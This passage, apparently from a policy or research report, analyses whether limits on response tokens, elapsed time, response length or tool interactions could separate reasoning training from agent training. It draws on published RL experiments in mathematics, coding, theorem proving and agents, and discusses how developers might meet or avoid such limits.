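| Golubev and colleagues' software agent | about 1,640 | 131,000 |
| The 60-turn software agents | about 1,090 | 65,536 |
| The household agent | up to 512 | 25,600 written |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent | about 150 | 6,000 |

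A limit of 10,000 tokens per response would catch only the mathematics run in this table. To catch the household agent as well, the regulator would have to lower the limit below 512 tokens, which is within Zhang's range for grade-school arithmetic. Since reasoning training puts all its text into one response and agent training spreads it over many, a per-response limit restricts reasoning first at almost any level.

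When agents think at length before each action, their token count per turn is closer to that of a long reasoning answer. In *SHERLOC*, the model's reasoning accounts for most of the tokens, and each additional turn is associated with about 7,042 more tokens on average. That is still less than a third of the 23,000 tokens in DeepSeek's average competition answer.

For the same agent, token count is a poor substitute for turn count. The correlation between the two was 0.694, so a linear relationship with the number of turns accounts for about half the variation in token use (0.694² ≈ 0.48). Much of the rest depends on what the agent reads. Two searches with the same number of turns can differ greatly in token count if one opens a file that many other parts of the program use.

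The name "maximum response length" could also mislead an inspector. Liang and colleagues set it to 512 tokens for their household agent, while DeepSeek's response cap reached 65,536. An inspector who compared only those numbers would conclude that the agent's episodes were 128 times shorter. But the agent's limit applied to each of its 50 turns, so the true ratio is about 2.6.

### Limiting elapsed time

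Time might seem better than tokens because agents have to wait for their tools. The length of an episode in seconds is roughly:

time = tokens written / generation speed + number of tool replies × average delay

Suppose a mathematics model writes 65,536 tokens, DeepSeek's later cap. Suppose also that a household agent writes 25,600 tokens over 50 turns in a simulation that replies in a tenth of a second, and that a software agent writes 500 tokens before each of 80 commands, or 40,000 in total. The table shows how long each episode takes at two generation speeds, ignoring the time the model needs to read its input.

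| Episode | At 50 tokens a second | At 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer | 21.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Household agent | 8.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Software agent, 1-second commands | 14.7 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Software agent, 10-second commands | 26.7 minutes | 16.7 minutes |

At the slower speed, the mathematics answer exceeds a 20-minute limit, but the software agent with fast commands does not. Only the software agent with slow commands exceeds a 25-minute limit. At the faster speed, the same is true of a 10-minute limit. The household agent takes the least time at both speeds, so the mathematics answer exceeds any time limit that the household agent exceeds.

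The software agent takes longer than the mathematics model only if its tools are slow enough. The two are equal when the average delay is:

(65,536 − 40,000) / (80 × generation speed)

That works out to 6.4 seconds per command at 50 tokens a second and 1.6 seconds at 200. A developer could make the agent's episodes shorter than the mathematics model's by running a few relevant tests instead of the full suite. New chips could have the opposite effect, because generating tokens faster makes the delays a larger share of the total time.

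The model's writing still seems to take up much of the time. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which generating episodes accounted for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning, and other work in which interaction with the environment took more than 15% of total training time. If both figures applied to one run, the environment would take up at least a fifth of the time spent on episodes. A limit on total time would then mostly restrict how much the model writes, much like a token threshold, but the result would also depend on the developer's hardware.

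A regulator could remove the hardware problem by ignoring writing time and limiting only the time a model spends waiting for outside replies. The mathematics model never waits, so it would always pass. But the household agent waits only five seconds in total, and the software agent waits 80 or 800 seconds depending on its tools. A one-minute limit would catch the software agent but miss the household agent, although both act dozens of times before anyone grades them.

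## Whether response length is a stable property of a training run

The thresholds above apply mainly to caps, which developers choose in advance. A regulator could instead measure the length of the answers in a training run. That seems fairer to a developer whose model rarely comes near a high cap. However, average length can change a lot within one run, and some of the causes have little to do with better reasoning.

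### Growth in two mathematics runs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its 10,400 training steps, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. The sharpest change came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that average length and accuracy both jumped then. The old cap was probably cutting off a fair number of answers, since raising a cap that no answer reaches would change nothing. If an inspector had measured average length at step 8,000, the result would have been a poor guide to the last fifth of the run.

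*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller run in more detail. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on mathematics with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The model learned to compress its reasoning to fit the cap. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell at first and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover.

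The developers then raised the cap to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to about 6,500, and accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off, and the developers saw a similar pattern when they raised the cap to 24,000 and 32,000. Some of the growth at 16,000 may have been a rebound, since the previous stage had trained the model to write shorter answers.

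### Longer answers and harder problems

The simplest explanation for growth in response length is that extra work helps the model answer correctly. If right answers to hard problems tend to include a check or a second method, GRPO makes both more likely, and answers get longer. DeepSeek favours this explanation. Its report describes more reflection and more exploration of alternatives as training went on, including a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait".

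Chen and colleagues found that their model learned more from hard problems. Starting from the same version of the model, with a cap of 24,000 tokens, they trained once on all 49,000 problems and once on only the 2,200 or so that the model solved in at most six of sixteen attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.2% to 63.3% with the full set and to 65.9% with the hard problems. This doesn't show that longer answers caused the improvement, but extra room is most useful to a model on hard problems.

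The choice of problems also affects average response length. Before training, Chen and colleagues discarded every problem that DeepSeek-R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens. If they had kept those problems, the average response would probably have been shorter, even with the same model and cap.

Some evidence suggests that the reflections themselves should not be given too much weight. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it wrote phrases like "wait" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

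### A loss that divides by length

Answers can also grow because of how the training algorithm weights tokens. Leaving out a clipping rule that limits the size of each update, the usual GRPO formula is:

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ rᵢₜ × Aᵢ

The goal of training is to maximize J. G is the number of responses to a question, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, Aᵢ is that response's advantage, and rᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. Dividing by |oᵢ| spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, so each token in a long response counts for less.

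Suppose a model gives two wrong answers to the same question, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, as in the earlier example of sixteen attempts with four right. Leaving out the factor 1/G, which is the same for both, each token has a weight of:

- −0.58 / 1,000 = −0.00058 in the short answer;
- −0.58 / 10,000 = −0.000058 in the long answer.

Training therefore penalises each token of the longer answer a tenth as much, so it favours long answers when the model is wrong. The effect is reversed for right answers. With an advantage of +1.73, training reinforces each token of a 1,000-token answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 10,000-token answer, so it favours short ones.

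*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the overall effect depends on accuracy, with high accuracy pushing answers to become shorter and low accuracy longer. The paper describes the effect as not very significant in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. In the sixteen-attempt example, the four right answers have a total advantage of 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9 and the twelve wrong ones about −6.9. The paper predicts a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens.

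Liu and colleagues take the bias in GRPO more seriously and propose a correction called Dr. GRPO. It divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum response length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the example, a wrong answer's advantage becomes 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. With a constant of 10,000, every token in either wrong answer has a weight of −0.000025, so the longer answer gets ten times the total penalty.

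They compared the two versions by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. At first, answer length and reward rose together under both. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. So the bias explains only part of the growth in this experiment.

It is less clear how much the bias affected DeepSeek's run, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. Chen and colleagues used a version of GRPO that weights every token in a group of responses equally, and their model's answers still grew when the cap rose, so this kind of length bias can't be the only cause of the growth.

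To rule out the bias, an inspector would have to read the code rather than rely on the algorithm's name. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by response length, and all five divided by it anyway.

### Growth where it does not help

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. If longer answers came only from useful work, right answers should have grown at least as much as wrong ones. The researchers attribute the increase in length mainly to wrong answers and found no evidence that longer responses led to better reasoning.

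Another possible explanation is that as the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which might need longer answers. A comparison by Samineni and colleagues is evidence against this being the full explanation. They trained another copy of the model only on its own right answers. It also got fewer problems wrong, but its wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones. The cap in these experiments was only 1,024 tokens, though, so they provide little evidence about reasoning that needs 20,000.

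Answers can also get longer on problems the model has already mastered. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model answered correctly in every attempt at the start of training. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems, but its answers to them still became longer as training continued, including on test problems it had never practised.

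They also counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more common on both easy and hard problems, but more so on hard ones. They conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard problems and carries the habit over to easy ones, where it adds tokens without changing the answer. A regulator who saw longer answers could therefore be seeing this habit rather than a new ability.

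### Runs in which answers get shorter or stay the same

Responses don't always get longer during training, either. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers applied reinforcement learning to a small model that answers questions about images and had already learned to follow instructions. The model's responses became much shorter early in training and then settled at a steady length, while its accuracy improved.

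*Rank-R1* (2025) describes models trained to judge which documents best match a search query. Their rewards rose throughout training, but their responses did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests the responses didn't lengthen because the models already reasoned sensibly before training and the task needs less reasoning than mathematics or code.

These runs consisted of reasoning episodes, like DeepSeek's, but their answers didn't keep getting longer. An inspector who expected such growth from every reasoning run would have misjudged them. The lack of growth also wouldn't show that the training had failed.

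### Rewarding shorter answers

Developers can influence how long a model's responses become during training. Long answers are expensive, so developers often add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the answer gets longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares several of these penalties.

One penalty, RLOO-LP, applies only to right answers and compares each with other right answers to the same question:

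reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. With α = 0.4, a right answer of average length gets 0.8, and one two standard deviations longer gets about 0.65.

Another penalty, ALP, is gentler on hard questions:

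reward = correctness − β × length × max(accuracy, 1/G)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and accuracy is the share of attempts at that question that succeed. Suppose β is 0.00001, the model attempts each question sixteen times, and a correct answer is 10,000 tokens long. If the model solves a question every time, the penalty for a correct answer is 0.1 and the reward is 0.9. If it solves the question only once, the penalty for that correct answer is about 0.006 and the reward is about 0.994.

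A length penalty also lets GRPO learn from questions that the model always solves. Shorter correct answers get higher rewards than longer ones, so the model learns to be brief. Even a tiny penalty can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences.

Wu and colleagues shorten answers without making length part of the reward. When every attempt at a question succeeds, their software calculates the mean length plus three standard deviations and cuts off any answer that is well over that limit. If the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, the software cuts a 2,000-token answer at 1,600. The shortened answer usually loses its final result and so gets no reward, which trains the model not to ramble. The method affects only about 0.5% of responses.

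In other kinds of training, the reward itself can encourage length. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about recordings and rewarded its reasoning for meeting a list of criteria. A longer explanation can meet more criteria, so they added a term that pushes the other way:

length term = 1 − length / L

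The developers choose the reference length L. If L were 1,000 tokens, a 200-token explanation would score 0.8 on this term and an 800-token one would score 0.2. The reasoning could shrink to almost nothing if the term were too strong, or keep growing if it were too weak. Yu and colleagues report that, with their combination of rewards, the reasoning settled at a stable length between these extremes.

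Developers can increase response length as well as reduce it. The researchers who trained the image model tried rewarding longer responses, hoping for more sophisticated reasoning. The responses became much longer, but accuracy barely changed.

### The most accurate length

Developers can control response length, but keeping answers too short can reduce accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of the same models with length penalties of different strengths, all with a cap of about 16,000 tokens. In most of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

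The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7% and wrote about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% and wrote more than 12,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on two coding benchmarks. Another model did about as well, or slightly better, without a penalty, so shortening answers doesn't always improve scores.

Longer reasoning still had a benefit in these experiments. When Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right on more problems as average length increased, though individual answers also became more scattered. Suppose a model with medium-length answers solves one problem in 90 of 100 attempts and another in 10. Its accuracy is 50%, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. If longer reasoning changes those counts to 55 and 40, accuracy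 falls to 47.5%, but the most common answer may now be right on both problems.

Limiting average response length may do little harm to developers of small models like these. But a developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one would still gain from longer reasoning, and so would have a reason to resist the limit.

### Cap, mean or 99th percentile

A law could limit the response cap, the mean response length, or the 99th-percentile length, which only 1% of responses exceed. The cap is the only one a developer knows exactly before training starts.

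Suppose a law had limited mean response length to 5,000 tokens when Chen and colleagues trained their model. They would have started the 16,000-token stage legally, with a mean of about 4,000, and exceeded the legal limit within the next 500 steps without changing the task, the reward or the token cap. The regulator would have had to stop a run it had allowed to start, or the developers would have had to change the training partway through.

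Developers could stay under the limit by adding a length penalty or using Dr. GRPO. The run would still be reasoning training, and its results might be no worse. In experiments on learning from right and wrong answers, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends with Dr. GRPO's corrected loss as with the ordinary one. Whether a run met a limit on mean length would thus depend on details of the algorithm that don't distinguish reasoning from agent training. An agent's developer could use the same methods to shorten its turns.

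A more cynical way to lower the mean is to add easy questions. Suppose a run contains 100 responses: 90 of 2,000 tokens, 8 of 10,000 and 2 of 30,000. The developer adds 400 simple arithmetic questions, each of which the model always answers correctly in 200 tokens.

| Quantity | Original run | With easy questions added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 3,200 tokens | 800 tokens |
| 99th percentile | 30,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
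| Response cap | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

The model still does the same work on the hard problems, and with an ordinary reward it learns nothing from the easy ones. The developer has to generate only 25% more text to cut the mean response length by three-quarters and the 99th percentile by two-thirds.

The 99th percentile has other weaknesses. DeepSeek used 512 responses in each training step, so only about five would lie above it, and a few unusual answers could move it a long way. It also equals the cap whenever more than 1% of responses reach the cap, which seems fairly common. Nohara and colleagues chose their cap so that fewer than 10% of responses would exceed it at the start of training.

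The cap doesn't have these problems, but it can overstate how much a model writes. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, gives the cap and the eventual average response length for two mathematics runs. The table also includes the second stage of the run by Chen and colleagues.

| Run | Response cap | Average length once settled | Cap divided by average |
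|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1 | 24,000 | about 9,000 | 2.7 |
| DAPO | 16,000 | about 5,000 | 3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, second stage | 16,000 | about 6,500 | 2.5 |

The average response length was roughly 30% to 40% of the cap in all three. A regulator who wanted to allow answers averaging 9,000 tokens would therefore have to set the cap at around 24,000.

Developers also change caps during training. DeepSeek doubled its cap, and Chen and colleagues had planned four stages with rising caps. A developer would have to declare the highest cap it intends to use and get permission to exceed it. The inspector could check the logs for responses longer than the declared cap. A developer could still try to evade the limit by having the model reason in chunks, each shorter than the cap.

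The mean and the percentile would be more useful as figures to report than as limits. A regulator could also ask the developer what share of responses reaches the cap. If one in ten does, the cap is probably constraining the model, and the developer may soon want a higher one. The developer could accept a lower cap without losing much if almost no responses reach the current one.

### What mathematics and coding would lose under a low cap

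A low cap does the most harm on problems that need long answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* points out that a response that is cut off usually gets no reward, even if its reasoning was valid up to that point. If a problem takes the model at least 10,000 tokens to solve, every attempt under a cap of 8,000 fails, and the model can't learn from the problem.

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained models of three sizes with caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and used their method of cutting unusually long answers with both caps. In testing, every model could write up to 32,768 tokens. MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems.

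| Model and test | Before training | Cap of 4,000 | Cap of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 43.1% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 55.1% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 72.4% | 65.3% | 73.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 84.0% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% |

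On the easier problems, training under the lower cap instead of the higher one reduced scores by less than one percentage point. On AIME, it reduced each model's score by about eight or nine points, and the largest model did worse than before training. That model's average AIME answer shrank from about 10,300 tokens to 2,600, although the test allowed far more. A training cap can therefore change how much a model writes even after training ends.

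A cap of 8,000 tokens did much less damage, at least with this method. Chen and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but their training under an 8,000-token cap did little more than recover its original accuracy. They needed a cap of 16,000 to reach 62%, which Wu and colleagues reached with 8,000. They reached 65.9% with a cap of 24,000. Raising the cap from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 worked better than using 24,000 throughout, which brought little improvement and took much longer.

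A temporary low cap can help, but a permanent one prevents the later stages of training. The same seems to hold for much higher caps, since R1-Zero improved when DeepSeek raised its cap above 32,768 tokens.

These results probably understate how much a universal low cap would hurt reasoning. The models in the table had all learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with a cap of at least 32,768 tokens. The results show that developers can compress long reasoning that a model already has, but not whether a model could learn equally good reasoning from scratch in 8,000 tokens. Under a universal cap, developers could still imitate models that were already public, but they couldn't use longer episodes to train better ones.

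In coding, how much a low cap hurts training depends on the kind of program. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python exercises with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The model's average score on the exercises' tests rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.90. Some of that improvement may come from learning to put code in the required format, since responses without a proper code block lost points. Still, the low cap didn't prevent useful training on small programs.

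Chen and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on contest problems, which are harder, with a cap of 24,000 tokens and then 32,768. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, rose from 44.4% to 51.8%. They didn't try a lower cap, so it is unclear how much the model would have improved with one.

A low token cap in mathematics training could also affect coding indirectly. Mathematics training alone, with caps that rose from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, raised the same model's score on that benchmark from 37.6% to 44.4% before it was trained on any contest programming.

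## Whether an interaction count survives tools, scripts and split episodes

Counting interactions avoids most of the problems with measuring text, but some cases are harder to count than the algebra problem or a forty-command repair. Many models now run programs while doing mathematics, a single command can run thousands of operations, and training software can split one task into several episodes.

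### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to run Python code in the middle of its reasoning. Whenever the model finishes a piece of code, the training software pauses it, runs the code in a sandbox, and inserts the output or error message into the text. The model then continues from there. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

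After 400 training steps with a code interpreter, the model scored 67.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% after 1,080 steps for a version trained to reason only in text. By the end of the interpreter run, about 98% of answers contained code. The number of working pieces of code in the model's answers to the 2024 and 2025 competitions rose from about 1,000 to about 5,000. If those totals cover 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems, the later figure is about 2.6 per answer.

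*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea with a 14-billion-parameter model. One problem in the paper concerns the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n. The model writes a program that finds the prime 17 and the number 110. It then runs a second program to confirm that 17² = 289 divides 110⁴ + 1, and answers 110, so the episode has two interactions.

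Each training step included 32 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 16,384 in total, and produced up to 45,000 tool calls. Even at the busiest steps, the average was about 2.7 calls per attempt. The developers capped episodes at 10 turns, then raised the cap to 15 for the last stage. The finished model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024.

A limit of zero interactions would ban both runs, although they train models to solve the same kind of problem as DeepSeek's run. It would also encourage longer reasoning. As the model trained by Feng and colleagues learned to use code instead of calculating by hand, its average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. A token threshold would encourage developers to use tools, so a regulator who imposed both limits would restrict training on mathematics both with tools and through long reasoning.

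Coding exercises raise the same problem. Plesner and colleagues used tests to grade short Python programs, but the model never saw the results. If they had shown the model which tests failed and allowed two more tries, each episode could have included two interactions. The exercises would have been the same, but a limit of zero interactions would have forbidden the training.

### Provers

Interaction counts are much higher in formal proof. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A person or a model builds the proof from tactics, small commands that each change what remains to be proved.

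*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each training episode begins with a statement and ends with a proof or a timeout. At each step, the system proposes tactics, runs them in Lean, and reads what remains to be proved. The system loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into parts, only the tactics in the longest branch count.

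Suppose a proof by induction uses one tactic to split the problem, three to prove the base case and five to prove the inductive step. The finished proof contains nine tactics, and its longest branch contains six, so its total reward is −6. The system may have tried hundreds of other tactics during the search. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with "only 300 simulations", each a small extension of the search. Lean returns a result for failed tactics as well as successful ones, so the interaction count is in the hundreds.

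An inspector who looked only at saved proofs would get a much lower interaction count. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system modelled on AlphaProof that removes unnecessary tactics from a proof before storing it for further training. In one representative run, the system shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) interacts with Lean less often because it submits one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time. It can also search Lean's library and run Python. During reinforcement learning, its average episode shrank from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. A model can therefore make fewer calls because it has improved at the task.

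Developers can also use Lean's step-by-step feedback without any interactions. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the model writes a complete proof, and training then uses Lean's results for each tactic. This raised one model's score on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary GRPO. In *OProver* (2026), the model submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and revises over a limited number of rounds, so it would have at least a few interactions.

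| Training method | When the model hears from Lean | Interactions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* | never | 0 |
| Lemmas, *Seed-Prover 1.5* | after each lemma it submits | about 15, falling to 10, including other tools |
| Single tactics, Hubert and colleagues | after each tactic it tries | probably hundreds |

A limit of zero interactions would allow only whole-proof training. Raising it would allow some agents before it allowed all the provers. *Seed-Prover 1.5* set a limit of 28 tool calls in its experiments, but Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent reached an 18% success rate with only 25. A limit of ten would allow most of the Python calls in mathematics, but it would also allow Wang and Ammanabrolu's text-adventure agent, which learned four-step quests in at most eight steps.

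### One call, many actions

An interaction count can also be too low. In one example from Shang and colleagues, a model has to count the ways to colour a three-by-three grid with three colours, given some restrictions on which squares may match. The model writes a program that tries all 3⁹ = 19,683 colourings and finds 24 that work, which counts as one interaction. A script with a similar loop could send forty emails and would also count as one interaction.

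Ordinary software agents can already do this. Luo and colleagues gave their agents a shell command that could create, search, edit and run files. A single command could both advance the task and update the agent's notes.

A model that puts forty commands in one script can't change the tenth after reading the output of the ninth. In the prime-number repair, the agent needed to see 4, 6, 8 and 9 in the output before it knew what to fix. A script can contain simple conditions, though, such as trying another loop bound if a test fails. It could also call a second language model to deal with anything unexpected. That model might then take forty actions, while the first model's log would contain one call.

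Another way to reach zero interactions is to have the model imagine the replies. In a single response, it would write a command, write the output it expected, and use that to choose the next command. Whole-proof training already works somewhat like this. Kripner and Straka explain that a model without feedback has to work out what each tactic leaves to be proved. It must learn to predict Lean's output as well as to choose tactics.

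Models can become good at this. Kripner and Straka include Goedel-Prover-V2 in this group and report that it scored 88.1% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Their own system, which gets feedback on every tactic, scored 50.8% with 16 attempts, though it used far less computation. But a website or a customer is much harder to predict than Lean, which follows fixed rules. A model trained entirely on imagined customers might learn to handle behavior that real customers don't show.

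If a second model plays the customer, its replies come from outside the model being trained, so a regulator can count them. The law would need to cover these replies explicitly, because a developer could otherwise claim that a conversation between two models involves no outside action.

### One task as one episode or as ten

Cutting a task into pieces is another way to lower the count. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Markovian Thinker* to save computation. Each token a model writes takes more computation when there is more text before it, so very long answers take a lot of computation. In their method, Delethink, the model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, and the software then clears its context. The model continues from the original problem and the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning.

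If C is the context size, m the amount carried over and I the maximum number of chunks, the longest possible answer is:

maximum length = C + (I − 1) × (C − m)

Five chunks total 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens, and 23 chunks total 96,000. The model gets one reward, for the answer at the end, and every chunk contributes to the update.

Delethink trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match or beat one trained ordinarily with a 24,000-token limit. A run limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 percentage points lower than Delethink, so the later chunks improved the score. After further training with 23 chunks, the model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 36,000 tokens, but it never wrote more than 8,000 without a reset. An 8,000-token limit on each context would have missed all of this reasoning.

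Counting every new prompt as a reply would lead to the opposite mistake. Software outside the model builds a new prompt at each chunk boundary, so a 23-chunk answer would appear to include 22 replies. But these prompts contain only the problem and the model's own words, so the count should include a reply only if it brings new information.

Applying the same method to an agent could hide real interactions. The table shows a 44,000-token mathematics answer, which Delethink would divide into ten chunks, and a software repair with forty interactions, divided evenly into ten pieces.

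| | Counted as one episode | Counted as ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer, tokens | 44,000 | up to 8,000 each |
| Mathematics answer, interactions | 0 | 0 each |
| Software repair, interactions | 40 | 4 each |

Under a limit of five interactions per episode, the repair is illegal if the developer counts it as one episode but legal if it is counted as ten. The model could do the same work in both cases, because a short summary could carry the necessary information from each of the ten episodes to the next.

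Developers already train agents to continue in this way. In one kind of task used by Luo and colleagues, the agent works through six shopping sessions, and the software clears the conversation after each one. Later purchases depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to save what it will need. Over the training run, the share of episodes in which it saved, retrieved and used notes beyond the required ones rose from 8.0% to 20.9%. Treating each session as a separate episode would hide that training taught the agent to work across all six.

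Across four kinds of task, agents trained with notes succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 48.0% for agents trained with CompactionRL, which teaches a model to summarise its own history. On shopping, the rates were almost equal, at 97.1% with notes and 97.5% with CompactionRL. Both methods let an agent continue after its context fills up.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* shows how work on one problem can be split into attempts that are rewarded separately. When the model runs out of context or tool calls, it can summarise its failed attempt and start again from the summary. Its reinforcement learning included problems that began with such summaries, and rewarded each new attempt for its own result. At 28 calls per attempt, a chain of eight attempts could make 224 calls while each attempt stayed within the limit.

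Sub-agents divide the work among models instead of over time. In the full Seed-Prover system, one model writes an informal proof, another turns it into a sketch with at least three lemmas, and the agent proves the lemmas. If a lemma is too hard, the system divides it again. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, within nine hours.

The developers reward the sketch-writing model for the quality of the sketch, as judged by Lean and other models, without waiting for the final proof. The model's training could therefore have an interaction count of zero even though the whole system interacts with Lean constantly. Osogami's rule for agents in operation would add up the actions across the network, but the developers may train each model in a separate run, with no network to count across.

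### Runs that mix mathematics, code and agents

A regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to a whole run, a family of tasks or a single episode. In their joint run, Luo and colleagues sampled four kinds of task with equal probability, and a developer could add mathematics to the same mixture.

Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes: 6,000 in mathematics with no interactions, 3,000 in coding with two each and 1,000 software repairs with forty each. The average is:

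(6,000 × 0 + 3,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 40) / 10,000 = 4.6

A limit of five on the run's average would allow all 1,000 repairs. A developer might also add easy questions to lower average response length, and that would allow even more repairs. If the law instead banned any run with even one long agentic episode, the developer would have to give up the mathematics as well or move it to a separate run.

A separate limit for each task family would catch the repairs if the developer put them in their own family. But families aren't always distinct. Software repair can include web research, and all four kinds of task in the joint run gave the agent a shell. A developer could also combine repairs with mathematics under a broad label such as "technical problems", which would lower the average again.

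A limit on each episode works best because a developer can't meet it by mixing episodes over the limit with shorter ones. To comply, the developer could keep the mathematics and the short coding tasks and remove or shorten the repairs. The inspector would check the logs for the highest interaction count in any episode, whatever the developer called the task.

### Exempting tools that only compute or check

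The simplest way to protect tool-assisted mathematics is to exempt sealed tools. A tool could count as sealed if it has no network connection, stores nothing between calls, and gives a reply that depends only on the request. Calculators, proof checkers and the library search in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, which uses a fixed version of the library, would qualify. The exemption could also cover tactic-by-tactic provers if each request included all the information about the proof so far that Lean needs.

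Some evidence suggests that such an exemption would do little to help developers train agents. The model trained by Shang and colleagues made thousands of Python calls in mathematics, but its score on BFCL, the benchmark for calls to outside software, fell slightly, from 63.1% to 60.8%. Its score on a set of science questions rose from 42.1% to 60.9%. Practice with a sealed tool seems to have improved its reasoning but not its general use of tools. This evidence comes from only one model and one tool-use benchmark, though, and the model had learned from 165,000 examples of tool calls before reinforcement learning.

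Without the requirement that a tool keep nothing between calls, the exemption would also cover software agents whose terminals are cut off from the network, including one that runs forty commands to make a repair.

Even with it, developers could get around the rule. A household simulator normally remembers that the agent has opened the fridge. Its developer could instead require the agent's software to send the full list of actions with every request:

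reply after action t = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ)

The simulator would replay the list of actions from the beginning, return the newest observation and store nothing afterwards. If it always responds in the same way to the same actions, it meets the definition of a sealed tool, yet the agent still practises household tasks one action at a time. Approving Python by name wouldn't help either, because a Python interpreter could run the simulator.

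An inspector would therefore need to see what the model does with the tool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the work of checking any rule on AI is identifying which models, data and code a developer used. For this exemption, the code would have to include the tool and the software that prepares its requests. The inspector would also need the sandbox's network settings and a random sample of real requests, to tell a search for prime numbers from a household simulator.

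### Counting changes that last

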